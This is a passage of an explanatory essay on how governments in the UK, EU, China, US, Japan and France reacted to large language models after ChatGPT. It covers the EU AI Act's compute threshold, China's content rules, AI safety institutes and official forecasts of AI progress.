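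Two years later, outsiders still thought the government needed to get better at looking ahead. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* recommended reorganising the Office for AI to provide "a better foresight function" and having a new taskforce on foundation models report directly to the prime minister. The government's advisers on the AI Council also called for policy that could adapt faster, because large language models were "driving a new wave of progress".

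### Europe's rules and China's turn

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 11 months after GPT-3. The draft sorted AI systems by intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would face strict rules, for example, while a spam filter would face almost none. A language model can do both and has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit the scheme.

European officials noticed this before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the member states' negotiations, proposed an article on general-purpose systems that would have exempted most of them. Under French and Czech chairmanship the member states reversed direction. In December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, they agreed that such systems should meet some of the strict rules if people might use them for high-risk purposes, but they left the details for later.

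In June 2023 the European Parliament added separate duties for makers of foundation models to its draft of the AI Act. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted such binding rules, partly because they feared they would hurt European companies such as Mistral. The final law, in force since August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks. Training GPT-3 took less than a thirtieth of that amount, while training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much as the threshold.

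The law also includes a binding version of recommendation 12. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. European officials can therefore hear about a large model before its release, though they learn how much computing power it took before they learn what it can do.

China's regulators first addressed language models as part of their efforts to control online content. In November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, they issued rules on "deep synthesis", which covered AI-generated text and dialogue as well as fake videos. In April 2023 they published draft rules specifically for generative AI, which required its output to reflect "core socialist values". The final version, published that July, was milder and exempted models that companies did not offer to the public.

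In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing general AI. The Chinese term is ambiguous, so the Politburo may only have been endorsing large models. Either way, general-purpose models had gone from one entry in a long list of research directions to a priority for the country's leaders.

### How long the change took

The table lists each government's first official document that was mainly about general-purpose or generative models or set separate rules for them. Delays are in calendar months.

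| Government | Document | Months after GPT-3 | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Announcement of £100m for a Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023 | 35 | 5 |
| China | Draft rules for generative AI services, April 2023 | 35 | 5 |
| Japan | AI Strategy Council's summary of AI issues, May 2023 | 36 | 6 |
| EU | Parliament's position on the AI Act, June 2023 | 37 | 7 |
| US | Commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies, July 2023 | 38 | 8 |
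| France | Launch of a committee on generative AI, September 2023 | 40 | 10 |

Different criteria would change some rows. If only laws in force counted, the delay after ChatGPT's release would be 9 months for China and 21 for the EU, and the United States would have no entry. As of June 2025, Congress had passed no law that broadly regulated AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

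ChatGPT came out thirty months after GPT-3, and six governments with very different politics then acted within five months of one another. If published research had been enough to make them act, some would probably have done so in 2020, 2021 or 2022. A few officials did react in those years, such as NSCAI's staff and the negotiators in Brussels, and the government-supported Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced its own very large language model in June 2021. But none of this led a government to reorganise its strategy.

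Public use best explains the timing. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, so ministers and voters had tried it themselves. In its letter to the president, NAIAC mentioned first that AI "now dominates the public discourse". ChatGPT was not much more capable than the models OpenAI had already offered to programmers, so governments that reacted to it could have learned most of the same things earlier.

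GPT-4 complicates this account because it was a real advance in capability, and OpenAI released it in March 2023, before every document in the table. The member states' agreement of December 2022 shows that work on such models was under way in Europe before GPT-4's release, but nobody can say how quickly the other governments would have acted if ChatGPT had remained the best chatbot available.

Warnings from the laboratories came too late to explain the earliest responses, but they seem to have influenced what governments did next. On 30 May 2023, after the British, Chinese and Japanese documents had appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In April, British ministers had described the taskforce mainly as a way to build up the country's own AI capability. By September it was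 called the Frontier AI Taskforce and concentrated on testing dangerous models. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, the investor who had predicted in 2018 that countries would compete over computing power.

In China, where company leaders were less prominent in public, the first rules were mostly about content. Governments therefore responded to the same shock with quite different policies, depending on what they already worried about.

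### Monitoring bodies in 2026

The taskforce became Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. Its technical staff test models for abilities such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, sometimes before release. In 2016 the council's subcommittee, made up of part-time members from 20 agencies, could read about milestones but had no way to test for them. The institute's main weakness is that it relies on companies for access to their models.

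The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their main new models before and after release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which fits the shift from safety towards security that the Congressional Research Service observed that month. In September 2025 the centre published tests showing DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance and security. Nine years after recommendation 11, a US agency was measuring what foreign AI could do, although its account of a rival's product is not neutral.

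The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them itself and fine developers. In China, companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Those checks deal largely with political and harmful content, so officials learn less from them about a model's abilities, such as whether it can do research.

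Unreleased models remain the hardest to monitor. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture, so anyone who tracked only public products would have underestimated what AI could do. An agency that can test models only when companies offer them has the problem the council predicted in 2016.

### What official documents now assume

Governments have mostly stopped predicting when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In a paper on the most capable models, the UK government argued that a model's risks depend on its capabilities and how people use it, not on whether it matches humans across every task. A model could therefore be disruptive or dangerous "without being an AGI". This argument avoids the main fault of the 2016 reasoning, in which a distant date for AGI made the whole subject look distant.

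The same paper offers five scenarios for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. A minister can check whether a policy would work in each of them, which is more useful than a single forecast. But scenarios without probabilities are hard to prove wrong, especially when they range from disappointment to very advanced AI and so cover almost every outcome.

| Document | Rate of progress | Date | What would count against it |
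|---|---|---|---|
| UK scenarios, 2023 | Differs by scenario | 2030 | An outcome outside all five |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | None | None for capability | Dangerous abilities in models far below the threshold |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | None | None for capability | Nothing specific |
| China's "AI Plus" policy, August 2025 | None for capability | 2027 and 2030, for adoption | Low adoption |
| UK AI Security Institute's trends report, December 2025 | Length of hacking tasks doubles about every eight months | None | A different trend in later tests |

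China's State Council still prefers targets. Under "AI Plus" it wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach over 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets can be met only if agents work reasonably well, but they are not tied to specific tasks that agents should be able to do.

The European threshold is based on the assumption that computing power is a good guide to danger, which becomes less true over time. If better methods keep halving the compute needed every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, developers in December 2026 could match a model from August 2024 with about an eleventh of the compute. A model that once needed 10<sup>25</sup> operations would then need about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and the presumption would no longer apply to it. The Commission can change the threshold and designate smaller models individually, so the law can keep up if officials use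 those powers.

Only the British institute's report gives a measured rate, which the institute's experts can check with the next round of tests. But the rate describes the past and applies to one kind of task. Ministers have not promised any particular action if the rate increases.

In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference that when officials negotiated the current EU budget, they expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050, and that they now expected it in 2026. Those negotiations took place between 2018 and 2020, so this is a rare admission of what officials assumed then. The new date turned out to be reasonable, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026. But von der Leyen did not define "human reasoning", and when critics asked for the evidence, the Commission pointed largely to statements by the heads of AI companies.

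The schedules for revising strategies have changed less than the technology. The U.S. Code requires a new research plan only every three years, and the same interval applies to NAIAC's reports. At METR's latest estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of software task that AI can complete would grow about a thousandfold in that time. Even at the eight-month doubling time that the British institute found for hacking, it would grow more than twentyfold. A government could instead revise its plan when a model reaches a chosen test result, such as completing a month-long software project.
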